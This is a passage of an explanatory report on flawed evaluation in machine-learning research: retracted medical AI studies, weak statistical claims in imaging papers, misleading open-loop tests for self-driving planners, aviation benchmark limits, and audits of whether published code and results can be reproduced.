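- **2021:** The journal published a separate critique by Simon Eickhoff and colleagues, who questioned the sample size and how the team had developed its model. The authors again defended the study.
- **April 2023:** The authors retracted the paper. While revising their reply to Verstynen and Körding, they had confirmed that their method overestimated the accuracy.

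The retraction came three years after Körding's email. Eickhoff would have preferred to keep the paper online alongside the critiques, and saw no fundamental difference between his objections and the later ones.

The original reviewers could have suspected the problem, since Verstynen first noticed it while rereading the paper. They would have had a harder time proving it, because the authors released code and data only after other researchers had criticised the study, and even then they didn't release everything.

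The same group has since run a larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), with 89 people who had suicidal thoughts and 65 who did not. *How "mindreading" AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts in the brains* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy was about 57% to 61%. If that means the share of people classified correctly, labelling everyone as having suicidal thoughts would have scored 58%. The brain scans may still contain a weak signal, but the accuracy is far below the original 91%.

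### Cancer microbes that weren't there

In March 2020, Nature published a study by Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues that seemed to offer a new way to diagnose cancer. They searched for microbial DNA in 17,625 samples from TCGA, the public cancer collection that also supplied slides for the pathology paper. They reported a distinctive mix of microbes in 32 of 33 types of cancer, and most of their models identified a cancer type with 95% to 100% accuracy. The study helped launch a company, Micronoma.

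Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious of a cancer microbiome study because its models relied on organisms that made no sense in human patients, such as species known only from the ocean or extreme environments. They downloaded the original data and found two major errors, which they reported in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*.

The first flaw was that Poore and colleagues had counted human DNA as bacterial. They had removed the DNA fragments that matched a standard human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes, but the filtering missed millions of human fragments. The database left out the human genome and included many unfinished bacterial genomes that contained stray pieces of human DNA, so the software labelled human fragments that matched those pieces as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had reported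 an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* DNA, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

The second error explains why the models were so accurate. Poore and colleagues had adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and this accidentally gave some cancer types distinctive values. For example, nobody had found any DNA from *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp, in the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, while very few other samples had a value that low. A model could identify the cancer from that value, and *Hepandensovirus* became the model's most important input for this cancer.

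Gihawi and colleagues posted their critique as a preprint on 31 July 2023, and a journal published it that October. In February 2024, Knight's group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. Nature's editors sent the criticisms and the reply to experts, who sided with the critics on some of the findings. Nature retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publication, and all its authors agreed to the retraction. By then it had been cited 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

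Researchers had already downloaded the faulty counts and published findings based on them in at least a dozen other studies, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. One was a 2022 paper in Nature Communications that used tumour microbes to predict survival and response to drugs. Its authors retracted it after they repeated their analysis with an updated method and couldn't get the same results (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, *Retraction Note*, 2025). Reviewers of that paper could have checked every step of the analysis and still missed the error in the downloaded data.

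A microbiologist on the original review panel might have questioned the presence of a shrimp virus in an adrenal tumour. Showing that the counts were wrong took much more specialised work. One of the labs behind the critique had developed the software that Poore and colleagues used to identify the microbes.

### Claims to beat earlier methods

A paper can report honest scores and still draw the wrong conclusion about which method is better. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. The main task was classification in 126 of them, such as deciding whether a mole is cancerous, and segmentation in the other 221, which means outlining something in an image, such as a tumour.

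More than 80% of the papers claimed that their new method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a statistical test. The typical lead over the second-best method was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method in a paper was really at least as good as the top-ranked one. Of the 347 papers, only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers reported enough information for this estimate. The probability was above 5% in 86% of these classification papers and above 30% in 58%. Among the segmentation papers, it was above 5% in 53% and above 30% in 25%.

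For classification, the calculation depends on the images that exactly one of the two methods gets right. If both are right or both are wrong, the image doesn't affect which one leads. A simple approximation is:

*standard error of the lead = √((d − lead²) / n)*

Here *d* is the share of images that exactly one method gets right, and *n* is the number of test images. Suppose *d* is 10%, the lead is 0.01 and the test has 500 images, the median for these classification papers. The new method then leads by five images. The standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0001) / 500), or about 0.014, which is larger than the lead, and the probability that the ranking is wrong is about 24%. With 4,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the probability to about 2%.

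Christodoulou and colleagues used a more exact version of this calculation. They started with no preference for either method, simulated many true accuracies that fit the reported results, and counted how often the second-ranked method came out ahead. They also concluded that confirming a 0.01 lead in accuracy requires a test set at least eight times the usual size, or about 4,000 images.

The weak point of this analysis is *d*, the proportion of images that two models both get right, because the papers seldom reported it. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five models on 12 medical imaging tasks. The median was 67%, and they assumed this figure for every classification paper.

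That assumption can be impossible for accurate models. If one method is right on 90% of the images and the other on 89%, both must be right on at least 79%. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 79%. The two methods would then never fail on the same image, which is unrealistic because some images are hard for any model. This value also maximizes *d*, at 21%, and therefore the probability of a wrong ranking.

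They repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% in place of 67% and found that their conclusions held. For the most accurate models, though, all three figures give the same result. If two methods have accuracies of 95% and 94%, both must be right on at least 89% of the images, so all three assumed figures are raised to 89%.

The next table shows how much *d* matters when the new method leads by 0.01, using the approximation above.

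| Images that exactly one method gets right | Probability of a wrong ranking, 500 images | Probability of a wrong ranking, 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 24% | 2% |
| 21% | 31% | 8% |

The study probably overstates the risk for papers with very accurate models, but its main point still holds. With 500 images and an accuracy lead of 0.01, the risk stays above 5% unless one method is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 2% of the images, and few pairs of models are likely to be that similar.

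The segmentation estimates rest on more assumptions. Papers usually measure segmentation with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap between the model's outline and the correct one to 1 for a perfect match. Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume how closely two methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image. They also had to estimate how much the scores varied, because many papers didn't report it. The median test set had only 62 images, but each image carries more information because the model labels every pixel.

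A claim can still be true when the probability is above 5%. At 24%, the new method is about three times as likely to be better as not. But the calculation accounts only for chance in which images ended up in the test set. If a team spends weeks tuning its own method and runs the older ones with default settings, the ranking can be wrong however many images it uses. Several images from the same patient also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

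### Which flaws reviewers could have seen

A MICCAI reviewer could have done the calculation above in a few minutes, with a reasonable guess at *d*. Other flaws were impossible to find without the data or the code. Reviewers can fairly be blamed only for errors they had some way of noticing.

| Flaw | What someone needs to find it |
|---|---|
| A lead too small for the test set | Both scores and the number of test images |
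| Too few patients | The number of patients, outcomes and inputs |
| Scores that contradict each other | The scores and the number of patients in each group |
| An input that gives away the diagnosis | A list of inputs and knowledge of the disease |
| The same patient in the training and test sets | A clear description of the split, or patient identifiers |
| Duplicate images | The images |
| A correct method with a mistake in the code | The code, and often the data |

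Published papers sometimes report scores that contradict each other, even though this is easy to check. Suppose a model is tested on 40 sick patients and 60 healthy ones. If it correctly identifies 90% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones, it classifies 36 + 48 = 84 of the 100 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 84%. A paper that reports 91% accuracy alongside those figures must contain a mistake. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that Fazekas and Kovács ran such checks on 100 highly cited papers on medical images and found inconsistencies in about 30.

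Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in four political science papers that predicted civil wars. Nobody could have caught any of those errors by reading the papers. Medical papers can contain the same kinds of hidden mistake, and reviewers rarely look at code.

Sometimes even having the data isn't enough to find a flaw. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out that software can find duplicate images by comparing the pictures, but needs patient records to find different scans of the same person. Some public datasets don't include those records. According to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, one oral cancer collection has 1,224 images from 230 patients and no record of which images came from the same patient. No one who uses it can split the images by patient, even if a reviewer asks for that.

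In other cases, the dataset shows which images came from the same slide, but researchers don't use that information. A popular malaria dataset contains 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides, and each file name includes the slide's identifier. Researchers still usually split the images cell by cell, which puts cells from the same slide in both the training and test sets, as *MalariaNet* explains. The first version of that paper made the same mistake.

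The pathology reviewer's objection about overlap with TCGA would have been right about some other papers. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared patient identifiers in the training data of pathology models with those in two popular tests built from TCGA slides. The highest scores on both tests came from models whose training data overlapped with more than 90% of the test cases. Papers on several later models present results on one of these tests as external validation without mentioning the overlap. The audit doesn't show how much the overlap raised scores, because the tests also differ in difficulty.

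## Driving and aviation papers: results that do not measure safety

Most of the flaws in the medical papers were specific to individual studies, but in research on self-driving cars, many authors and reviewers accepted the same test, so a weakness in that test affected many papers.

These papers present planners, programs that decide where a car should go over the next few seconds. Many recent planners are end-to-end, meaning that one trained system turns camera images into a path. In an open-loop test, researchers give the planner data from a recorded drive and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took, so the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the car follows the plan, and its movements change what happens next.

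Suppose a planner always steers slightly too far to the right. In a closed-loop test, this error would build up until the car went off the road, but it never builds up in an open-loop test because every new plan starts from the human driver's position.

### The nuScenes planning test

nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Researchers test planners on 150 of them, which add up to 50 minutes of driving. At each test point, the planner gives six positions for the car, half a second apart. Papers usually report two measures:

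- **L2 error:** the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's actual position at the same moment.
- **Collision rate:** the share of plans in which a box representing the car, placed at the planned positions, overlaps another road user.

A low L2 error shows that the planner imitated the human driver, which isn't quite the same as driving well. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that could merge now or a little later. Both choices may be fine, but the one the human driver didn't make counts as an error.

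The collision rate does not measure safety either, because the other road users only repeat their recorded movements. If the planner brakes, the car behind won't slow down. Published rates are often around 0.3%. If 0.3% of three-second plans ended in a crash, the car would crash about every 17 minutes. A real car keeps making new plans, so this figure is not its crash rate.

The usual software also reports collisions that never happened. It places road users on a grid of half-metre squares, which makes some of them appear larger than they are. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that the software counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

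Papers don't even calculate L2 error in the same way. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes two methods. The evaluation of UniAD, a well-known planner, used the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds. Other evaluations used the average of all the errors up to each of those times. If a plan's errors at half-second intervals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1 metres, the first method gives 1.13 metres when averaged over the three times, and the second gives 0.54. UniAD's error is 1.03 metres by the first method and 0.69 by the second.

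*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists further differences between papers, including which road users and moments each paper left out.

### A planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu built a driving planner from a small neural network. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its speed, its acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It received no data from cameras or from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

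They added the inputs one at a time and compared the results with VAD-Base, a planner that used cameras as well as the car's own motion.

| Planner's input | Average L2 error | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| The same, plus acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| The same, plus speed | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| The same, plus the command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
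| VAD-Base, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

The network's L2 error was about 20% lower than VAD-Base's. Its collision rate was higher, but only by two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues called it an "impractical toy". The network did this well without being able to see pedestrians, so a good score is no evidence that a planner can avoid them.

Their comparison with UniAD is less fair. Their table gives UniAD's error as 1.03 metres, more than three times their network's, but they calculated the network's error by the more lenient method. By that method, UniAD's error is 0.69 metres, still much higher than the network's.

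The last input in the table, the command, is also a form of data leakage. It comes from the recording, so if the car moves more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds, the planner receives a command to turn left. This reveals part of the path the planner is supposed to predict. UniAD and VAD received such commands too.

### What the cameras contributed

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, where "ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and turning. They removed the car's past positions from the blind network's inputs, because a human driver had produced them, and scored all the planners with the same software.

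Without the past positions, the network still had an L2 error of 0.35 metres. VAD had an error of 0.37 metres and UniAD 0.46 when their planning modules also received ego status. When Li and colleagues removed ego status from both systems entirely, the errors rose to 1.25 metres for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, lower than both.

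This works because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. For most of those three-second stretches, the best guess is that the car will keep moving as it already is.

Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs. They also counted how often its plans crossed the edge of the road, which the usual measures do not include.

| VAD's input | L2 error | Collision rate | Plans crossing the road edge |
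|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its L2 error grew by only nine centimetres. Halving the speed reading made the error more than eight times as large. The blank images also raised the collision rate by nearly two-thirds and road-edge crossings by half, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that the cameras hardly affected planning is a little too strong. The cameras seem to have improved safety in ways that the L2 error barely reflected.

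The new measure, road-edge crossings, also changed the ranking. The blind network had a lower L2 error than UniAD, but its plans crossed the road edge more often (2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59%). Used alone, however, the crossing rate is no better than L2 error as a measure of safety, because VAD's rate was lowest when its input indicated that the car was standing still and it planned almost no movement.

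Improving one measure of safety can worsen another. UniAD normally adjusts its finished plan to steer away from other road users. In Li and colleagues' test, this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. Someone who saw only the usual two measures, which leave out road-edge crossings, would have thought the adjustment made the car safer.

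### How the test spread

Three planners that relied on this test appeared at leading computer vision conferences: ST-P3 (ECCV 2022), UniAD (CVPR 2023) and VAD (ICCV 2023). According to *nuCarla* (2025), UniAD also reported a closed-loop test, but the code for it was not released.

Researchers had known about the problem for years. Caesar and colleagues warned in 2021 that L2-based measures were unsuitable for judging long-term planning, and Caesar was also the first author of the original nuScenes paper. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide for reviewers and authors, traces the evidence back to a 2018 study. It says that the creators of nuScenes deliberately did not propose a planning test. Others began using the data to test planning around 2022, apparently unaware of the earlier work, and the test became popular partly because a paper that used it won a prestigious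 award.

The guide's history is plausible, though it rests partly on private communication. The guide says that nobody can know which of the ideas tested on nuScenes work until someone tests them properly. It doesn't claim that all of them were wrong.

A reviewer could have suspected this problem without the code or the data by asking how a car that just kept going straight would score. But reviewers usually judge a new method against the results in earlier papers, and here those papers used the same test.

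Outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked UniAD's developers for more closed-loop evidence, because CVPR keeps its reviews private.

Papers still report nuScenes planning results, but some now add other tests. *ReAL-AD* (ICCV 2025) calls nuScenes a key benchmark and also reports closed-loop results. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports L2 error and collision rate on nuScenes, along with results from two newer open-loop tests and one closed-loop test.

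### The case for open-loop tests

Open-loop tests are quick and reproducible, and they use real camera images. Li and colleagues criticize these tests, but they also point out that simulated images and drivers differ from real ones.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* presents a planner called UAD and defends open-loop testing, arguing that the problem is the choice of data and measures. Of the 6,019 nuScenes test samples, 5,309 have a command to go straight, so the easy cases dominate the average. The test still distinguishes between planners on turns. UniAD's L2 error was 0.98 metres going straight and 1.48 on left turns, while UAD's was 0.84 and 1.39.

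The collision results on turns are much weaker evidence. UAD's rate on left turns was 0.22%, compared with 0.55% for UniAD, but there were only 301 left turns, so the difference is about one sample. Better measures won't help much with so few difficult cases.

*DriveE2E* (2025) makes a similar argument for open-loop tests with more complex traffic. But the ranking of UniAD and VAD was not consistent across its open-loop and closed-loop tests, and the paper concludes that closed-loop testing is still essential.

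NAVSIM, a newer test, is meant to fix both the data and the measures. Dauner and colleagues removed moments in which continuing at the same speed scored above 80 out of 100, and moments in which the human driver scored below 80, often because of faulty labels. In the training data, this cut the average score for continuing at the same speed from 78.7 to 22.4 and raised the human drivers' average from 90.9 to 94.9.

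NAVSIM also replaces L2 error with a score based on what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds:

*score = collision × road × (5 × time gap + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12*

The first two terms are 1 if the car causes no collision and stays on the road. If the car leaves the road, or hits a vehicle or pedestrian through its own fault, the whole score is zero. The time gap is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision. Suppose a plan meets all these conditions and is comfortable, but makes only 60% of the progress it safely could. Its score is (5 + 2 + 3) / 12, or 0.83.

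This comes much closer to judging driving, but it is not a closed-loop test, because the planner can't revise its plan during the four seconds and other road users still don't react to it.

### How well open-loop results predict closed-loop ones

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test because L2 error and collision rate did not fully reflect how well a planner drives. The test uses 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, with situations such as merging and emergency braking.

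Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and the Bench2Drive driving score across seven planners. A correlation of −1 would mean that planners with lower errors always scored higher. The figures in their table give a weaker correlation of about −0.14. UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. A moderate relationship is still possible with so few planners, but L2 error is a poor way to choose between them.

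NAVSIM did much better, with an encouraging correlation of 0.90, but the sample was only eight planners and some of their ranks still changed. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, despite having the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's driving score on its cautious driving, because CARLA penalises cars that go too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because they also say that the results for these eight planners follow Bench2Drive's rules, which count slow driving separately from the driving score.

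A high driving score doesn't necessarily mean safe driving either. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A planner that finishes a route after hitting one car scores 60 out of 100, while one that stops halfway without hitting anything scores 50. Readers need to see collisions separately to judge safety.

### Rankings that change with the test

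UniAD and VAD have now had so many tests that their results can be compared directly. The first row below comes from the UAD paper, the next two from Li and colleagues, and the Bench2Drive rows from Wang and colleagues. The last row comes from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), which uses HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that builds realistic images from recordings of real drives.

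| Test | UniAD | VAD | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 error at one, two and three seconds | 1.03 m | 1.22 m | UniAD |
| L2 error averaged over time, with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37 m | VAD |
| Plans crossing the road edge, with ego status | 1.59% | 2.47% | UniAD |
| Bench2Drive score, with slow driving penalised | 37.72 | 39.42 | VAD |
| Bench2Drive score, with slow driving counted separately | 45.81 | 42.35 | UniAD |
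| HUGSIM score | 32.1 | 16.1 | UniAD |

The test and the versions of the two planners both differ between rows. Even so, a paper could truthfully report that either planner is better.

Some of these differences are also tiny. According to *nuCarla*, UniAD completed 16.36% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an offence and VAD completed 15.00%, or 36 routes against 33. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. *nuCarla* also describes MomAD, a later planner, as an incremental improvement at 16.71%, which is less than one route more than UniAD.

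*WorkIng* (2026) tested smaller versions of the two planners in simulated roadworks and found their closed-loop results too close to say which was better. UniAD completed more of the route (80% against 76%), but VAD committed fewer offences for the distance it covered. An open-loop test can't show this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

Look also compared UniAD's planner with 16 planners that follow hand-written rules. Researchers widely regard such planners as outdated and seldom include them in comparisons. Look kept the part of UniAD that interprets the camera images and replaced only the part that chooses the path. Nine of the 16 scored higher on HUGSIM than UniAD's own planner, which scored 32.0. The best scored 41.8.

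In 182 runs, UniAD's planner hit another car. The best rule-based planner completed the route in 31 of these with the same information about its surroundings, so UniAD's planner was at fault there. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and *Look* does not establish whether planning or perception was at fault. The rule-based planner had no advantage over UniAD's when another car steered straight at it.

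The best planner in the open-loop test had an L2 error of 0.74 metres but scored only 34.9 on HUGSIM, while the HUGSIM winner had an error of 0.87 metres. The collision rate also depended on the software used to calculate it. The open-loop winner had a higher collision rate than UniAD by UniAD's method (0.75% against 0.28%), but a lower one by Li and colleagues' stricter method (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the extra collisions under UniAD's method came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the older software put it in the wrong place.

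### Errors in simulator tests

Closed-loop tests are more convincing, but researchers can get them wrong in many ways. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* lists errors that its authors see repeatedly in papers using CARLA:

- Some papers compare scores from different tests as if they were the same test.
- Some researchers train a planner in the simulated towns reserved for testing it.
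- Some leave out the dangerous situations or use the wrong amount of traffic.
- Some copy an old, weak result for a rival planner while citing its newer, stronger version.
- Some call an easier test by the name of a harder one.
- Some claim the best result so far by comparing their planner only with outdated ones. The guide says that several papers at leading conferences did this in 2024.

The guide names no papers and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common each error is. The researchers who wrote it know the field well, but they aren't entirely neutral about which tests people should use, since they recommend NAVSIM, which comes from their own group's GitHub account.

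Results also vary by chance. Traffic in a simulator can develop differently from one run to the next, and training the same planner twice can produce planners that drive differently. For one CARLA test, the guide reports that getting a trustworthy average required training a planner three times and testing each version three times. It criticizes conference papers for going back to reporting single runs. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a safety test with realistic images, runs each scenario 100 times.

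Software failures can also look like bad driving to someone who sees only the final score. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports on published planners that its authors submitted to the CARLA leaderboard, which tests planners on secret routes. One planner, LAV, ran out of memory after route 53. The leaderboard gave it zero for every route on which the software crashed and did not report an error.

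Updating a simulator can change a planner's score nearly as much as switching to a better planner. Look notes that UniAD's HUGSIM score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions of the simulator with different scenarios and scoring. That 8.8-point gap is nearly as large as the best rule-based planner's lead over UniAD. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise a car for driving in the oncoming lane, which would be a serious omission in a test of road safety.

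*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that planners tested on Bench2Drive have already seen its test towns during training. A good result on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a planner can handle an unfamiliar town. The lack of external validation in medicine is a similar weakness.

Researchers disagree about how much a simulator's artificiality matters. Caesar and colleagues argue that every simulator introduces systematic biases. According to the guide, there is no known evidence that CARLA has led researchers to the wrong conclusions. Its example is TransFuser, a planner developed entirely in CARLA, which beat most of the 463 entries in a 2024 NAVSIM competition after the organisers retrained it on real images. That result suggests good methods can carry over from simulated to real images. It doesn't show that a car that avoids crashes in CARLA will avoid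 them on a road, and NAVSIM is itself partly a simulation.

### What reviewers can ask for

The guide recommends that reviewers reject any paper from 2025 onwards that bases its claims only on nuScenes planning, and that they insist on at least three runs of a closed-loop test. It advises authors to politely refuse reviewers' requests for nuScenes results.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) are less strict in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They would keep open-loop results but treat them only as evidence of imitation. For a strong claim, they want at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. They also ask authors to report results on rare situations, examples of failures, the simulator version and the random settings used.

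These requests are sensible, but even a paper that meets all of them would show only how a planner performs in particular simulated situations, which is far from showing that it is safe on public roads.

### Aviation papers

Tests in aviation papers may also fail to measure safety, but few reviews of these papers are public, so there is little evidence of how reviewers handle the problem. The examples below show the limits of the tests, but not how often authors or reviewers overlook them.

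Many papers on engine maintenance use C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet engine records from NASA, to predict how long an engine will last. A common measure is the average size of the error, which treats early and late predictions alike. But predicting a failure 20 flights too early wastes the airline's money, while predicting it 20 flights too late means the engine may fail in the air. A single predicted number also gives engineers no measure of its uncertainty.

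ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers have built neural networks that imitate its advice and proved, for example, that a network never gives certain advice when another aircraft is in a particular position. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a test on a sample of cases, but it covers only one piece of advice at a time, much as an open-loop test covers one plan at a time. Two aircraft could still come too close if a sensor mismeasured the distance or a series of individually reasonable turns brought them together.

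A camera system that guides landings could have a similar gap. It might estimate an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway with an average error of one metre, but that average doesn't show where the aircraft would touch down, because each error affects the next picture the camera takes. If all the test pictures came from clear days, the result also doesn't measure how well the system works in fog.

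## Attempts to rerun published work

Other researchers could run so many driving tests on UniAD and VAD because both teams had released their code. Without code, outsiders can look for contradictions in a paper's numbers but can't check how those numbers were produced.

Rerunning the pneumonia paper requires getting the team's code and X-rays, running the code on a different computer, and then checking whether the accuracy matches the published 94%. Some papers fail at each stage, so the number of papers that share code is a poor estimate of how many results could be reproduced.

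### Whether code and data exist

Few medical papers come with code. Of the 153 cervical cancer studies reviewed in *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* (Vazquez, Rojas-García and colleagues, 2025), six shared code and 20 had freely available data. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts only seven papers with code among 117. One of the links returned an access error, and others led to only part of the code.

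Radiology does somewhat better. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (2025) covers 113 deep learning models. Their developers released the training code for 25 and the trained model for 13. Of 120 simpler regression models, 88 were available, probably because authors can print them as formulas.

It is unclear what share of studies on Alzheimer's disease detection shared code or models. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) reports that eight of its 70 studies, or 27%, did so, but eight out of 70 is 11%. The review's percentages fit a total of 30 studies.

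Open code is much more common at general AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five of these conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. These figures are based on what authors wrote in their papers, so some of the linked code or data may not be available.

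Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, tried to download the code for 2,871 papers from CVPR 2025. Of these, 1,962 had a link that seemed to lead to the paper's own code. They could download the contents of 1,559 of these links, and 1,267 (44% of all the papers) included code for training or testing the model. They found the trained model for only 746 papers.

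They also report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, but their tables only partly support this. The share of papers with training code fell at all five, by 11 percentage points at ICCV since its previous meeting but by only about one point at ICML. The share with any code, for either training or testing, held steady at ICLR and ICML.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for driving or aviation papers, so the CVPR figures are the closest substitute for driving.

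Autonomous driving researchers often work for companies, which can make their promises to release code unreliable. Suppose a carmaker's team submits a planner to CVPR and writes that it will release the code after acceptance, subject to commercial review. The reviewers can't run the code, but they may count the promise in the paper's favour. After acceptance, the team posts a description of the planner online with a note that the code is coming soon. If the company's lawyers then block the release, the paper stays published, and the team has technically kept its promise because the release was subject to commercial review.

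This example is hypothetical, but Hicsonmez and colleagues write that such notices are easy to find on pages more than a year old. Two of the three researchers work for a car-parts supplier's research lab, and they list company secrecy among the main reasons for missing code. A common compromise is to release the trained model and the code for testing it. Outsiders can then check the score but can't see which data the team trained the model on.

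### Whether the code runs

In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers managed to run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that shared it. They didn't check the results.

In 2026 the STAI-X conference tested the code of its accepted papers before publishing them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes the process. For each figure and table, the paper's authors filled in a form giving the command that produces it, how long the command takes and how much of the result outsiders can reproduce. A software agent, meaning a language model that can run commands by itself, then spent up to 30 minutes on each item. A second agent checked the findings and judged whether the authors needed to do anything. People approved every request to the authors before it was sent.

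The agents examined 133 figures and tables from 36 papers.

| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced new results | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Code did not produce new results | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 113 | 133 |

Nearly two-thirds of the items failed to run, but most of these failures did not point to a mistake by the authors. Usually, a full run needed more time or computing power than the audit had. Some authors had also warned that they couldn't share all their data. The agents asked for action only if they found a significant problem that the authors could fix. In one case, the authors had estimated a running time of five hours, far over the limit, but the agent noticed that the central part of the code was missing and asked for it.

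The 20 requests went to ten teams. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of those concerned a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, four added data, and two revised their papers. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because STAI-X would not publish a paper with an unresolved request.

The conference eventually closed all 20 requests, but that doesn't mean anyone had reproduced the 20 results. The agents recommended closing nine after running the code successfully, and another six because the missing code had arrived, although they still couldn't run the full experiment. In one of the remaining cases, a human reviewer found that the agent had overlooked a calculation that was in the code all along.

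The authors' forms helped the agents but could also mislead them. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers, three times with the completed forms and three times with blank ones. The agents judged that the authors needed to act in 58% of assessments with the completed forms, compared with 72% with blank ones. For one table, the instructions on the form were to assemble the numbers from saved results, and all three agents that had the completed form did so. An agent without it went back to the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

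### Whether the result matches

The most careful recent attempt by people to rerun papers covers AI in general. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues picked 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone.

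Their standard for success was generous. They counted one paper as a full success after completing one of its ten experiments. They counted another as a partial success although, of its 68 experiments, one matched and about seven didn't. The sample is also so small that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with data alone.

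Gundersen and colleagues found that poor descriptions of the data hindered their attempts to reproduce papers, while messy or incomplete code was not much of an obstacle. They failed to reproduce any of the four papers that didn't explain how the data was split, or any of the five whose dataset didn't match the version online. Reviewers can at least check the description of the split without running any code.

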